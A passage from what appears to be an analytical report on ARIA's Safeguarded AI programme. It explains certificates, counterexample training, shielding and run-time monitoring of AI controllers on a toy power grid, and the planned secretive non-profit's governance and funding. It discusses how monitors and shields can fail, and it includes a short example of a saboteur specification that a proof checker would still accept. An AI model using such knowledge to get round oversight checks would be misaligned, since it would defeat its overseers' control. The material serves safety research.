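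The last function gives a very low bound, and a search for the lowest bound would choose it. But that bound depends entirely on having the right variance. With a variance of 0.04, the function's average rise is infinite and the rule gives no bound. The function in the third row gives a weaker bound but covers every variance up to 0.04, so it certifies a whole class of models, which is what ARIA wanted for cases where engineers are unsure of the numbers.

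None of this helps if the true variance lies outside the class. If the variance were 0.09, the true risk would be about 3%, three times the limit, and the checker would still accept the fourth-power certificate for a bound of 0.36%.

The bound also grows with time. The fourth-power certificate proves the 1% limit for only 27 steps, and after 2,778 steps the bound exceeds 100% and is no longer informative. The last function in the table does much better, keeping the bound below one in a billion for a whole day of one-second steps if the variance really is 0.01. No function could guarantee safety forever, because Gaussian disturbances have no maximum size and will eventually push the frequency over the limit. ARIA therefore asked for guarantees over a finite period.

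### Searching with counterexamples

For the toy grid, a person can guess the function. For harder systems, researchers often train a neural network to be the function, and a solver then searches for states where the conditions fail. Abate, Ahmed and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Synthesis of Lyapunov Neural Networks*, worked through an early example with two variables:

dx/dt = −x + xy, dy/dt = −y.

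They wanted to prove that the system settles at zero from anywhere within a circle of radius 100. It does if some function, comparable to energy, is positive everywhere in the circle except at zero and always decreases as the system moves towards it. They trained a network with two hidden neurons to satisfy these conditions at randomly chosen points. The solver then searched the whole circle for a point that broke them, and found one. The researchers added it to the training data and retrained the network. The solver found a second counterexample, and after the third round of training it proved that there were no more.

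Sampling alone would have accepted the first, faulty network. But the loop is not guaranteed to finish, and it was slower with larger networks. In the timing tests, a network with a single layer of five neurons took 71 seconds on a circle of radius 500, while every two-layer network timed out at radius 200.

ARIA wanted a frontier model to run this kind of search and to choose its method freely. ARIA's list of possible certificates included barrier functions like B, records of a solver's reasoning, and bounds that software propagates through a network layer by layer. All of them would support statements of the same general form: if one condition holds for part of the system at one time, then the probability of another condition at a later time lies between two stated numbers. The certificate language was meant to combine these methods, so that one proof could split a problem into cases and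 use a different method for each.

Dalrymple and colleagues also outlined how to train an AI to write such proofs. One language model would translate the existing mathematical and computer science literature into formal statements, and another would try to prove them. Each success would become training data. They argued that this could be fairly safe even for a capable system, because the AI would interact only with a proof checker and would learn little about the outside world. That argument is hard to reconcile with ARIA's plan to start from frontier models, which have already been trained on much of the internet.

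### Results on computer chips

Some of the best results with learned certificates come from chip design. In *Neural Model Checking* (2024), a project that ARIA partly funded, Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues trained small neural networks to certify circuits. One circuit repeatedly fills and empties a buffer. The network gives each state of the circuit a number, which falls from 14 to 1 as the clock ticks and can jump back to 14 only after the buffer has been full. Since the number cannot fall for ever, this proves that the buffer will always become full again.

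The researchers tried 194 verification tasks based on ten standard designs, allowing five hours for each. Their networks had just two hidden layers, of eight and five neurons. The method completed 93% of the tasks, compared with 80% for the best commercial tool and 60% for the better of two academic ones. Its main failure was on a design called VGA, where training got stuck on all ten tasks and the commercial tool solved every one.

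Training generally took minutes, and only four tasks needed another round because of a counterexample. Checking took longer than training on 97% of the tasks, which complicates the idea that certificates are hard to find but easy to check. The network was a certificate in the sense that its existence proved the property, but the solver still had to establish that the conditions held in every state. On the toy grid, the identity with the square established this. A more complete certificate would include the solver's step-by-step reasoning.

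Completeness matters for trust as well as speed. The researchers relied on a general-purpose solver, which is far more complicated than the checker ARIA had in mind. Existing formats let solvers record their reasoning for a simpler program to check, and ARIA's list included two of them, Alethe and LFSC. With such a record, a bug in the solver could waste time but could not get a false proof accepted.

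Another approach is to train "self-proving models", which prove to a fixed verifier that each output is correct. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) describes these models, but treats the need for a hand-crafted verifier as a limitation and trains its verifiers instead. For ARIA's purposes, a hand-crafted verifier would be preferable because people can inspect it.

### Results on systems with random disturbances

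Circuits follow exact rules, so these proofs involved no probabilities. Physical systems are usually subject to random disturbances, so researchers use supermartingales in proofs about their controllers. A supermartingale is a quantity that never rises on average, like a gambler's money in a game that favours the house.

*Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (Badings, Koops et al., 2024) certifies neural-network controllers that must reach a target without first entering an unsafe region. The certificate is a second neural network, whose score is at most 1 at the start and falls on average at every step until the system reaches the target. Proving a 99.9999% chance of success requires the score to be at least a million everywhere in the unsafe region. Because the score falls on average, the chance that it ever climbs that high is at most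 one in a million.

The software cannot check infinitely many states, so it divides them into small cells. It tests the centre of each cell with a safety margin that depends on how steeply the score can change. If a cell fails only because it is too large, the software divides it further. If the centre itself breaks a condition, the software returns it as a counterexample, and the learner adjusts both the certificate and the controller.

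This takes much more computation at high levels of assurance. If the start and the unsafe region are one unit apart, a score that climbs from 1 to a million must be extremely steep somewhere, so the cells have to be tiny. Badings and colleagues had the network learn the logarithm of the score instead, which needs to climb only from 0 to about 14. In one of their examples, at 99.99%, this allowed cells more than 60 times as wide in every dimension. They could then consistently verify probabilities as high as 99.9999%, well beyond ARIA's standard of 1 in 10,000. Their method assumes that disturbances have a maximum size, so the toy grid's Gaussian noise would first need a cut-off.

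Reinforcement learning often produces a value function, an estimate of how much future reward a controller can expect from each state. Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026) proved in *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* that, with a suitable reward and under certain conditions, subtracting this function from a constant gives a valid certificate. Training a controller could therefore also produce most of the evidence that it is safe, which may make certificates easier to find.

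The theorems cover continuous systems, but the experiments used a grid world, a board of squares on which an agent moves with some randomness. The researchers computed the value functions directly from equations, which is possible on a small board. The theorems also concern controllers that satisfy the specification with probability 1, whereas an operator who can tolerate a small risk over a limited time needs a quantitative bound.

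### How far this is from a power grid

Checking by cells works well for a few variables but quickly becomes infeasible as more are added. If each variable needs 100 divisions, a system with two variables has 10,000 cells. One with ten variables has 10²⁰, and a computer checking a billion cells a second would need about 3,000 years. Most regions do not need such fine cells, so using larger ones there helps. But a national grid has hundreds of generators and substations, each with its own variables, and no such refinement will make a full division feasible. Abate, Contro and colleagues also observed that existing ways of finding supermartingale certificates scale poorly to large or continuous state spaces.

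The chip results are more encouraging about size, because a solver can reason about enormous numbers of states at once without listing them. But this relied on every circuit having an exact description in a formal language, and the solver did not have to handle chance or a neural network controller.

To measure progress, ARIA looked for applications that come in several sizes, from almost trivial, through sizes that standard methods handle routinely, to one that would be "a game-changer". The two-variable example is close to trivial, and faster computers alone would not be enough to extend the method to the largest size.

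The most plausible approach is to prove things about parts of the grid and combine the results. For example, engineers could treat a neighbouring region's effect as an unexplained disturbance and rely on a guarantee that it stays within a certain range. The toy controller could cope with a disturbance of up to 0.3, where the worst-case risk is about 0.14%, but not with one of up to 0.35. Each region would then need a certificate covering both its own controller and the guarantee it gives other regions.

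Dalrymple and colleagues also recommended this approach, but noted that some AI components have no formal specification, so software would have to work out what each part should guarantee. The guarantees also need to be loose enough for every region to meet and tight enough for its neighbours to rely on, and guarantees that satisfy both conditions may not always exist.

A grid also changes constantly. ARIA's thesis gave new rooftop solar panels as an example of a change that makes a network model out of date, and each update to the model could invalidate a certificate. *VeRecycle* (2025) reclaims what it can from an old certificate after a system changes. Its example system has only two coordinates, but the idea would matter more on a grid, where starting again would take much more work. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) covers the related task of monitoring certificates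 while the system is running.

ARIA could have avoided some of this work by checking each action as it came up, instead of certifying a controller for every situation in advance. That option was part of the policy-training objective. The search for certificates continued after the machine-learning area ended. In its 2026 thesis, ARIA asked the theorists in the tooling area to expand the types of systems for which people can "synthesise proof certificates".

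## Training controllers that can be certified

A search for a certificate can succeed only if the controller is safe, and it usually goes faster if the controller is simple. ARIA's fourth objective, policy training, was to produce neural-network controllers that were safe and simple and still did their jobs well. The starting point was reinforcement learning, which adjusts a controller so that it more often chooses actions that have earned a high reward.

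Reinforcement learning alone gives no guarantee. It trains a controller to achieve a high average reward, so the controller may still risk a rare disaster if its reward is high enough the rest of the time. Engineers can add a penalty for disasters, but Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues noted in *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (2023) that rewards often only approximate the specification, and that training may not find the best controller anyway. Kong, Escobar and colleagues wrote in *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) that engineers then tend to fail to certify the controller, retrain it and try again, with no clear guidance on what to improve.

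ARIA wanted engineers to use the verifier during training, and suggested doing so through training on counterexamples, shielding and run-time verification. The controller had to perform well in typical situations and have a safety guarantee over a "finite horizon", meaning a fixed period such as ten steps on the toy grid. A backup controller would take over whenever verification of the main one failed. The backup could perform worse, but it needed a stronger guarantee across a wider range of situations. ARIA was mainly interested in harm the AI system itself might cause, so the controller did not have to protect the grid from every storm.

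### Training on counterexamples

Suppose corrections on the toy grid use reserve power, and a network has learned to save power by ignoring deviations of up to 0.2 and cancelling larger ones. The specification still allows at most a 1% chance of reaching the limit within ten steps, starting from 0. Engineers can prove that the network meets it by using x⁴ as the danger score and showing that the score rises on average by at most 0.001 per step.

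When the network does not respond to a deviation x, the average rise is 0.06x² + 0.0003. At x = 0.2 this is 0.0027, so the verifier returns 0.2 as a counterexample. The engineers add that state to the simulated runs in the training data, and the network learns to respond to smaller deviations. To pass, it must respond to any deviation above about 0.108.

In this case the retraining was a mistake. The original controller's true risk was below 1 in 10¹⁴, and the exponential function (e^(8x²) − 1) / (e⁸ − 1) from the earlier comparison certifies that the risk is at most 0.07%. The counterexample revealed a weakness in the certificate, but the engineers changed the controller, which made it waste power. A common remedy is to train the certificate and the controller together, so that either can change.

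The loop may also never finish, because fixing one state can break another. *Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Robust Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2025) therefore sets a time limit, after which the attempt counts as a failure. Each round can also take a lot of computation, since the verifier has to search every state. *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (2026) runs a quick search for counterexamples first and uses the full verifier only if that search finds nothing.

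Kong and colleagues' software divides the possible states into cells and calculates how badly each certificate condition could fail anywhere in each cell, rather than relying on individual counterexamples. Training then adjusts the controller and the certificate to reduce the total of these possible failures. If the total reaches zero, the conditions are proved to hold everywhere. The tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) recommends a similar approach, because networks trained on a verifier's bounds can be much easier to verify.

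### Making the network smaller

Size was a particular problem for ARIA because its controller would start as a copy of a frontier model. Many neural networks contain units that either pass a signal on or output zero. In the worst case, a verifier has to consider every combination of these two states, and each extra unit doubles the number of combinations.

ARIA listed several ways to shrink the network. Pruning removes connections or whole units that contribute little. Distillation trains a small network to imitate a large one. Low-rank decomposition replaces a large table of weights with the product of two thin ones, which might reduce a million numbers to 40,000. The decomposition reduces the arithmetic but leaves the number of units unchanged, so it probably helps less with the combinations. Removing layers also helps verifiers that pass bounds through the network, since the bounds tend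 to get looser at every layer.

Distillation looks like the most plausible of these for a frontier model. The large model, or teacher, would train a small student, and only the student would control the grid. The student might do well in ordinary conditions but badly in rare ones, of which it had seen few examples. This could be a serious weakness, since ARIA wanted its controllers to cope better with adverse events. Engineers would also need to verify the student itself, because a proof about the teacher would not apply to it.

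### Checking each action at run time

Certifying a network for every situation in advance can take exponential computation. ARIA therefore also considered putting a fast verifier inside the deployed system, to check each action just before it happens. It cited a design called black-box simplex, from Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*. At every step:

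1. The main controller proposes a command.
2. The backup controller adds a sequence of further commands that should keep the system safe.
3. A decision module uses a model of the system to check the whole sequence.
4. If the sequence passes, the module carries out the first command and stores the rest. If it fails, or the check takes too long, the module carries out the next command from the last sequence that passed.

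Older simplex designs needed a backup controller that engineers had proved safe in advance, but in this design both controllers can be faulty. The system stays safe as long as it starts with a safe stored sequence, the decision module is correct and the model is accurate.

A version for the toy grid needs very little computation. Suppose a faster neural controller proposes a correction that would bring the deviation to m, plus the usual noise. The backup, u = −0.5x, would then run for nine steps. After the first step, the average of x⁴ is m⁴ + 0.06m² + 0.0003. The backup can raise it by at most 0.00036 per step, or 0.00324 over nine steps. So

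P(|x| reaches 1 within 10 steps) ≤ m⁴ + 0.06m² + 0.0003 + 0.00324.

The bound is at most 1% only if |m| is at most about 0.236. If the deviation is 0.2 and the neural controller proposes no correction, the bound is 0.75% and the decision module allows it. If the deviation is 0.3, the bound without a correction would be 1.7%, so the backup takes over and halves the deviation, which lowers the bound to 0.54%.

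This check is more lenient than the one in the counterexample loop, where a deviation of 0.2 could not be ignored with the same x⁴ score. It is more lenient because the neural controller now has to be safe for only one step, since the backup could handle the other nine.

Noise will occasionally push the deviation above 0.472, where even the backup fails the check. The backup can still run. The previous check already accounted for this risk, so its 1% bound holds for the rest of the ten steps it covered. But the operator has no guarantee beyond those steps until an action passes the check again.

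Mehmood and colleagues required their stored sequences to be safe forever, whatever disturbances occurred, which is a stricter standard than a ten-step bound. No sequence on the toy grid meets it with Gaussian noise. Capping the noise would not be enough, because a fixed list of corrections cannot react to disturbances and the errors would add up. This is a good reason for ARIA's choice of a backup policy, which responds to the current state.

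Finding a safe sequence also depends on the application. Mehmood and colleagues gave the example of a car that steers to the side of the road and stops. An electricity grid has no equivalent to stopping, so its backup has to keep balancing supply and demand.

Engineers can use the same kind of condition before deployment. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) describes both a run-time monitor with a fallback controller and a way of using a verifier to check whether the network would ever break the monitor's rule. On the toy grid, this check would mean proving that the network never proposes an m outside ±0.236, so that the fallback controller would never have to take over.

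### Shielding

A shield blocks unsafe actions while the controller is still learning. ARIA proposed restricting the network's choices during training to actions that the verifier would accept, which on the toy grid would be corrections with |m| up to 0.236. ARIA planned to train in simulation, where accidents are harmless, so the main benefit would be efficiency. The network would spend no training time on actions it could never use, and would learn to choose the best of the remaining ones.

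*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested shielded and unshielded agents on small boards with hazards such as slippery ground near lava. Shielded agents earned high rewards early in training and rarely slipped into the lava. The unshielded agent eventually earned a reasonable reward but kept falling in. On another board, the unshielded agent never learned to avoid an adversary that could catch it, and its reward stayed low. A safety constraint can therefore also improve performance, at least when unsafe actions reduce reward.

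Traditional shields need a complete model of the environment. ARIA expected to have a world model, but calculating the long-term risk of every action in every state of a large grid would be very slow. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) trained a network to estimate the chance that a whole multi-step manoeuvre would finish safely. In a simulated city, this method was considerably safer during training than shields that look only one step ahead, and did the task equally well. However, the network's estimate is not a proven bound on the risk. *ProSh* (2025) also uses a learned estimate of risk. Its formal guarantee depends on that estimate's accuracy, and its theory covers only environments without randomness.

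Engineers who do not know the probabilities can estimate them as the agent explores. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) did this in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They had to balance exploration against safety, since an agent may need to visit a dangerous area to find out how dangerous it is. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses ranges of probabilities and guards against the worst case in each range. Performance recovers as more data arrives. This method is close to ARIA's plan to certify a controller against a whole class of models.

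### What a ten-step guarantee covers

The run-time check on the toy grid limits the risk of failure to 1% over the next ten steps, but not over a whole day. The decision module repeats the check at every step and allows up to 1% again. In the worst case, all of that risk falls on the first of the ten steps each time, and the chance of a failure reaches 63% after 100 decisions.

The toy grid is much safer than this worst case. Even if the neural controller always brought the deviation to 0.236, the risk over a day of one-second steps would be about one in a billion. But that figure comes from a separate calculation with the Gaussian curve, and the ten-step checks do not prove it.

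An operator who wanted to limit the day's risk to 1% could divide that limit among the 86,400 decisions, leaving about one in ten million for each. The x⁴ certificate is far too weak for this, since its bound is 0.35% even when m is zero. A better certificate would help, but the specification also has to ensure that the controller can still keep the grid stable in later steps. Otherwise, a controller could keep the frequency steady for ten steps by draining every battery on the grid, leaving no stored energy for the eleventh.

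The other option is to track the risk as it accumulates. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows why this is necessary and hard. In one example, an agent can choose to take a 10% risk at the first step and another at the second, and faces an unavoidable 10% risk at the third. If the limit is 20%, the agent can take either optional risk alone, for a total of 19%, but taking both brings the total to 27%. A shield that has no record of the first choice cannot determine whether allowing the second risk would exceed the limit.

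Heck and colleagues proved that no shield, even one with a perfect memory, can always keep the total risk of disaster within a limit such as 50% without ever interfering with a safe controller. They used an example like this. Suppose the limit is 50%, and chance sends a controller into one of two rooms, each with a button that causes a disaster. A controller that would press the button in only one room is within the limit, but one that would press it in both is not. When the controller is about to press the button in the first room, the shield cannot determine what it would have done in the second.

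Safe shields therefore have to block some acceptable behaviour, but some block much less than others. Heck and colleagues tested shields on a delivery drone's controller, which had a 24% chance of an accident without a shield, above the limit of 20%. One standard shield allowed every action and left the risk at 24%. Another removed all the risk but allowed only 21% of the actions. The researchers' own shields stayed within the limit and allowed between 54% and 66% of the actions when they could use the agent's history.

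Their shields also handled at least 700 decisions a second. But the largest model in the tests had about 87,000 states, and the researchers assumed that it was completely correct. A grid with just 17 switches, each either open or closed, has more states than that.

### Whether certified controllers can compete

ARIA had to show that a certified controller could outperform uncertified ones on an important system. In 2023 the state of the art was far from this. Žikelić and colleagues trained a controller to move a point through nine rooms without touching the walls, with a small random disturbance at each step. An ordinary learned controller sometimes hit a wall, and an earlier method for training a controller and certificate together produced no guarantee.

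They solved this by dividing the journey into short legs and training a separate controller and certificate for each, with a limit of four hours per leg. The final route had three legs, with guaranteed success rates of 72.3%, 61.5% and 74.5%, which multiply to only about 33% for the whole journey. None of the simulated runs they plotted touched a wall, so the guarantees were probably far below the controller's real success rate. Multiplication would still be a concern for a grid certified region by region, because ten independent guarantees of 99% combine to give only 90%.

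By 2026 the guarantees were stronger. Kong and colleagues trained controllers for four systems and proved that each would reach its target safely with a probability of at least 95%. The hardest system was a model of NASA's XV-15, an aircraft with tilting rotors, which had to move from near-hover to forward flight. All four controllers succeeded in every simulated run. But the proofs allow up to a 5% chance of failure, which is 500 times the limit in ARIA's example of a safety specification.

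The work also took a lot of computation. Training took nearly 23 hours for an aircraft model with only three variables. When the researchers certified existing controllers instead of training new ones, a system with five variables took about 32 hours. With ten variables, they could give only a statistical result, which leaves a small set of states where the certificate may fail. Another paper, *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025), reports formally verifying only that a drone moving in two dimensions would stay within a certain set of states.

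Kong and colleagues' results show that networks can be both useful and certifiable on small systems. This is necessary for ARIA's claim but far from sufficient. None of this work shows that certified controllers perform better. Kong and colleagues could not compare their controllers directly with those from existing methods, because no existing method addressed the same problem.

The run-time approach has handled much larger systems. Mehmood and colleagues tested black-box simplex on 15 simulated F-16s flying towards the centre of the same circle. The system had 240 variables, which the method could handle because its decision module examines one plan at a time instead of every state. The main controller would have flown the aircraft into each other, and the backup used neural networks that the researchers did not trust. The collision-avoidance system was unsafe without the run-time checks,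 but with them the aircraft stayed at least 1,500.5 feet apart, just over the required 1,500.

There was also some evidence that run-time checks improved performance. With four aircraft, both systems were safe, but the unchecked one made large detours and kept the aircraft at least 5,342 feet apart. With run-time checks, the aircraft came within 1,600 feet of each other and flew much closer to straight lines. This is probably the best argument that guarantees can improve performance as well as safety, because a system that checks its plans precisely can use a smaller safety margin than an unchecked system needs.

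That saving depends on an accurate model. A margin of half a foot is enough only if the simulation is almost perfect, and the F-16 simulation included no random disturbances. In a separate test with disturbances, the check took about 2 milliseconds for seven robots whose motion followed simple linear equations. But Mehmood and colleagues considered the same kind of check intractable for large nonlinear systems.

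Speed could also be a problem. The researchers' laptop simulated each F-16 about 55 times faster than real time, and the controllers made a decision every two seconds. In that time, the laptop could simulate 15 aircraft, one after another, only about seven seconds ahead. More computers would help. Late answers would not make the system unsafe, but the system would fall back on its stored plans more often.

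Run-time checking seems the most promising of the three methods for ARIA's purposes, and ARIA kept the design in its 2026 thesis. The main controller can be of any size, and engineers can replace it with a better one without proving anything new about it. It could be an LLM agent loop, which is ARIA's example of an uncertified competitor. The certified system would then do worse than that competitor when the backup overruled a good action and better when the backup prevented a serious failure. Which effect is larger would depend mostly on how tight the certificates are and how well the backup performs.

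## The non-profit that was to do the work

ARIA wanted a single organisation to do all the research on these machine-learning problems, publish little of it, and receive almost a third of the programme's money. It had divided the theory of the modelling language among many small grants. The theorists had one or two projects each and could change direction every month, and ARIA would judge them largely on how much they built on one another's work. ARIA wanted a different arrangement for machine learning partly because the four objectives depended on each other, but mainly because it feared what other people might do with the results.

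### The case for secrecy

A proof checker works in the same way whatever a specification is for. On the toy grid, a saboteur could ask for

P(|x| reaches 1 within 10 steps) ≥ 99%.

A controller that raises the frequency by 0.2 at every step meets this specification with a probability above 99.9%. The checker would accept a proof of this just as it would accept a proof of safety.

In the 2024 thesis, ARIA called the machine-learning work "a recipe for AI systems that certifiably behave in accordance with arbitrary specifications". It said it worried that the people who write a specification may leave out others it affects. For example, a grid operator could specify that its equipment must never overload, but leave the controller free to cut off the districts least likely to complain. In its rules on intellectual property, ARIA said more bluntly that it expected successful work to make AI misuse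 substantially easier, as well as accidents less likely. It therefore wanted to stop the results from spreading "irreversibly". Nobody can recall a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, once outsiders have copied them.

This argument is stronger for some kinds of misuse than for others. A saboteur who already controls the toy grid doesn't need a proof, or even AI, and an attacker would rarely have an audited model of a real grid. But unreliability also holds back people who want to give AI a large task. A repressive government might hesitate to automate its surveillance with a system that sometimes ignores instructions, and a method for making AI meet any specification would remove that obstacle. Bengio raised a similar concern about a later project of his own, telling Fortune (2026) that even a safe method could be misused "in the wrong hands for political reasons".

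In the tooling area, by contrast, ARIA required teams to work in public by default, release their code under permissive licences, and promise not to use any patents aggressively. ARIA hoped that companies and countries would eventually use these tools to check certificates from each other's AI systems, which would be harder if many owners held rights over the tools. Teams in the applications area could keep ordinary commercial rights to their products.

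The tools can be open while the methods stay secret, because someone checking a certificate does not need to know how the AI found it. Dalrymple also pointed to zero-knowledge proofs, which convince a checker that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. The organisation could have used them to show a distrustful rival that its controller met a specification without handing over the controller. He noted that the computing power required was substantial but falling.

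Still, the open tools limited what secrecy could achieve, because anyone could have used the public language and checker with another powerful model. Secrecy would have protected only the training methods and fine-tuned models, so its value depended on how far they were ahead of everyone else's.

### From a subsidiary to a separate non-profit

ARIA became stricter about the host's legal form. In the 2024 thesis it wanted "a single institution", which could be a new body or a unit or subsidiary of an existing one, so a commercial AI company could have done the work in one of its own departments. In August 2024, ARIA's *Request for Expressions of Interest* (2024) invited people to help set up a single non-profit, although the thesis that ARIA revised that month still allowed a unit or subsidiary. A later version, ARIA's *TA2 — Request for Expressions of Interest*, left out "non-profit". In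 its April 2025 call, ARIA ruled out for-profit companies and barred universities from hosting the work directly.

| Document | Possible host | Money from other sources | Inventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thesis, 2024 | A new body, or a unit or subsidiary of an existing one | Co-funding from at least one partner | Mostly trade secrets |
| Request, August 2024 | A non-profit, either new or affiliated to an existing body | From at least one source before the programme ends | Mostly trade secrets |
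| Later version of the request | An organisation, either new or affiliated | No longer among the listed characteristics | Mostly trade secrets |
| Calls of April and June 2025 | A non-profit, which may be an affiliate of a company or university | At least £3.6 million, promised in advance | For applicants to propose |

ARIA's only explanation for the exclusions was that it did not expect companies and universities to meet its standards of governance and security. For companies, the concern was probably that directors answer to shareholders, who may prefer a profitable release to a cautious one. For universities, it was probably that academics build their careers on publishing and that university buildings are full of students and visitors.

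AI companies and universities could still take part through an affiliate, a British non-profit with its own board and legal structure. The affiliate could use the parent's brand, take its money and license its technology. ARIA presented this to AI companies as a way to expand into several infrastructure markets. It cited the Francis Crick Institute and the Alan Turing Institute as examples of the kind of body universities might create.

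Even with a separate board, an affiliate is not independent if its parent controls something essential to its work. This organisation would have needed a frontier model to fine-tune, and the companies that develop the best models often do not release the weights. A parent that supplied the model could threaten to withdraw it. ARIA evidently saw this risk, because it asked applicants to explain how they would obtain enough computing power and money without compromising their governance.

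### The board and its powers

The 2024 thesis called for a diverse board to govern publications and releases. The board's sole mission would be to ensure that AI's expected benefits to humanity and society substantially exceeded its risks. From August 2024, ARIA wanted the board to govern the technology's development and deployment as well, and to ensure that decisions served "humanity and society at large".

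The wider remit was an improvement, because a board that can only block releases cannot stop its own staff from building something too dangerous to keep. But the new mission was vaguer. Directors can at least try to compare benefits with risks, whereas they can see almost any decision they make as a service to humanity. ARIA also wavered over whether this was the board's "sole" mission or its "key" one, and settled on "sole" in 2025. The difference matters when the public interest conflicts with the organisation's growth, because a board with a sole mission has no second duty to weigh against the public interest.

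Applicants had to explain how the organisation would choose and replace board members, and what would motivate those members to do the job properly. They also had to pick a legal form that would keep profit motives from dominating. ARIA's suggestions included a trust, a charity and a community interest company. British law restricts what charities and community interest companies may do with their assets, which is presumably why ARIA listed them. Applicants also had to make features such as non-profit status as hard to change as possible.

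Even an immutable non-profit can lose control of its technology. For example, some of its staff could start a company, and the non-profit could grant that company an exclusive licence to its training methods. The company would then decide who uses the methods, even though the non-profit's board and charter had not changed. In its June 2025 call, ARIA asked applicants how they would prevent this and similar losses through restructuring or a successor body.

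ARIA was more flexible about how to protect inventions. At first it preferred trade secrets to patents, which makes sense because a patent application discloses the invention. In 2025 it dropped this preference and asked applicants when they would patent an invention, keep it secret, or release it openly in the public interest.

The organisation also needed a procedure for reviewing every proposed release. Releases included publications, commercial licences, model weights and internet access that let outsiders use a model without having a copy. Even the programme's own applications teams would have had to wait for approval before using some of the tools ARIA expected them to test.

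By April 2025, ARIA expected the organisation to make these decisions itself, with the social scientists in the scaffolding area only red-teaming its procedure. This made the board more important, because someone inside the organisation would have to act on any faults the social scientists found.

The tooling teams were due to finish their software in August or September 2027 and then hand its maintenance to the machine-learning organisation. This was a poor fit for an organisation designed to prevent leaks, which would also have had to run a public software project and keep it separate from its secret work.

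### Security, location and outside money

ARIA wanted to prevent leaks of model weights and even of "most concrete algorithmic ideas". The thesis mentioned strict non-disclosure agreements and rules about staff devices. In 2025, ARIA referred applicants to examples of suitable measures in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Sella Nevo and colleagues for the research organisation RAND.

Ideas are harder to protect than weights. Weights are a very large file that can stay in one building, with alarms on every connection out of it, while an employee who changes jobs can take ideas along. Protecting weights is also still an unsolved problem. A UK government call for information, *Secure AI infrastructure*, asked how to better detect and prevent theft over the fast connections between AI chips, computers and storage.

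ARIA asked for "world-class cybersecurity" without specifying which attackers the organisation had to withstand. This left a large part of the budget undefined, since keeping out a foreign intelligence service costs far more than keeping out ordinary criminals.

The organisation had to be in the UK. According to the administrative questions in ARIA's *Call for proposals* (2025), more than half of a project's costs and staff time normally had to be there too, and researchers from abroad would have to move. In the 2024 thesis, Dalrymple had listed as an open question whether the programme could attract strong enough people to the UK. ARIA therefore wanted evidence that applicants could recruit, ideally letters from researchers promising to join if the bid succeeded.

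ARIA also hoped the organisation would cooperate with foreign safety institutes and leading AI companies, partly so that nobody felt pressure to race ahead at the expense of safety. It would have shared safety-critical information while keeping its algorithms secret. The two are often hard to separate, because a good explanation of why a method is safe tends to include how it works.

Finally, applicants needed promises of at least £3.6 million, equal to 20% of ARIA's award, from other funders. Some of this would cover non-research expenses. The promises could be conditional on winning, which made them easier to get for a team that might not yet have an organisation. A donor would owe nothing if the bid failed, and could rely on ARIA's scrutiny if it succeeded. The rule did little to make the non-profit independent of ARIA, which could still have supplied 83% of the money. Applicants had to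 explain separately how they would eventually manage without ARIA's funding.

### The application

An application could be up to 50 pages, with up to 10 for five technical questions and up to 40 for nine organisational ones. The organisational questions covered the mission, legal structure, funding, security, incentives, recruitment, management, benefit to the UK, and international cooperation. ARIA acknowledged that it did not know the best structure for such a body. It reserved the right to pass applicants' general governance ideas to their competitors, which was sensible because the winner could then adopt the best of them.

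The technical questions were, in short:

1. What research directions will you try, and why is each one promising and difficult?
2. How will you use increasingly automated AI research to speed up your own?
3. How will you divide money, computing power and staff among the four objectives?
4. How will you measure progress on each objective, and how well do off-the-shelf tools already score?
5. How will those scores change over two years, given both your work and general progress in AI?

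ARIA encouraged applicants to list many research directions and expected them to abandon most, which helps to explain why the technical section is short. A detailed research plan would soon have been out of date, but a badly designed legal structure would have been much harder to abandon.

The fifth question was the most revealing. Suppose a team measures the share of an AI assistant's patches to a grid model that engineers accept. An off-the-shelf assistant scores 30% in 2025, and the team expects its own to score 80% at the end of 2027. That looks like an improvement of 50 percentage points. But if an ordinary assistant would score 70% by then anyway, the team has added only 10:

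contribution = score with the team's work − score from general progress alone.

With only the fourth question, ARIA would have compared the team with the tools of 2025 and credited it with all 50 points. The fifth shows that by April 2025 ARIA already saw a risk of paying for abilities that AI companies would soon supply anyway. It also told applicants to assume that AI progress would not slow down. Seven months later, in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple gave this as the reason why a dedicated team now seemed much less valuable.

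The team's work could still have been valuable as general models improved. The team could have fine-tuned each new model as it appeared, and used it to do research faster, as the second question suggested. If fine-tuning added 50 points to a weak model's score and still added 30 to a strong one's, the money might have been well spent. But applicants would have needed evidence for this forecast, and they could not have tested it on the new modelling language, which did not yet exist.

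The forecast also weakened the case for secrecy. If general-purpose models were going to score 70% anyway, anyone who wanted to misuse this ability could get most of it elsewhere, and the board would control only the last 10 points. ARIA would have been paying for elaborate measures to protect a small advantage.

### Whether £18 million was enough

With the minimum outside funding, the organisation would have had £21.6 million for two years, or about $29 million at mid-2025 exchange rates. The closest comparison is LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal that Bengio launched in June 2025, the same month ARIA opened the competition for the £18 million. LawZero had 15 staff and had raised $30 million, which Bengio expected to last about 18 months (SiliconANGLE, 2025). At that rate of spending, ARIA's organisation would have run out of money around June 2027, just before it was due to take over the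 tooling software and half a year before the end of the programme.

The comparison is rough because LawZero planned to hire more people, so the $20 million a year was for more than its first 15 staff. LawZero also wanted to develop a new kind of AI, while ARIA's organisation would have adapted existing models, which needs much less computing power than training a frontier model from scratch. ARIA also suggested a relationship with the AI Research Resource, the UK's public computing facilities for AI, and free or cheap access would have let the budget cover more.

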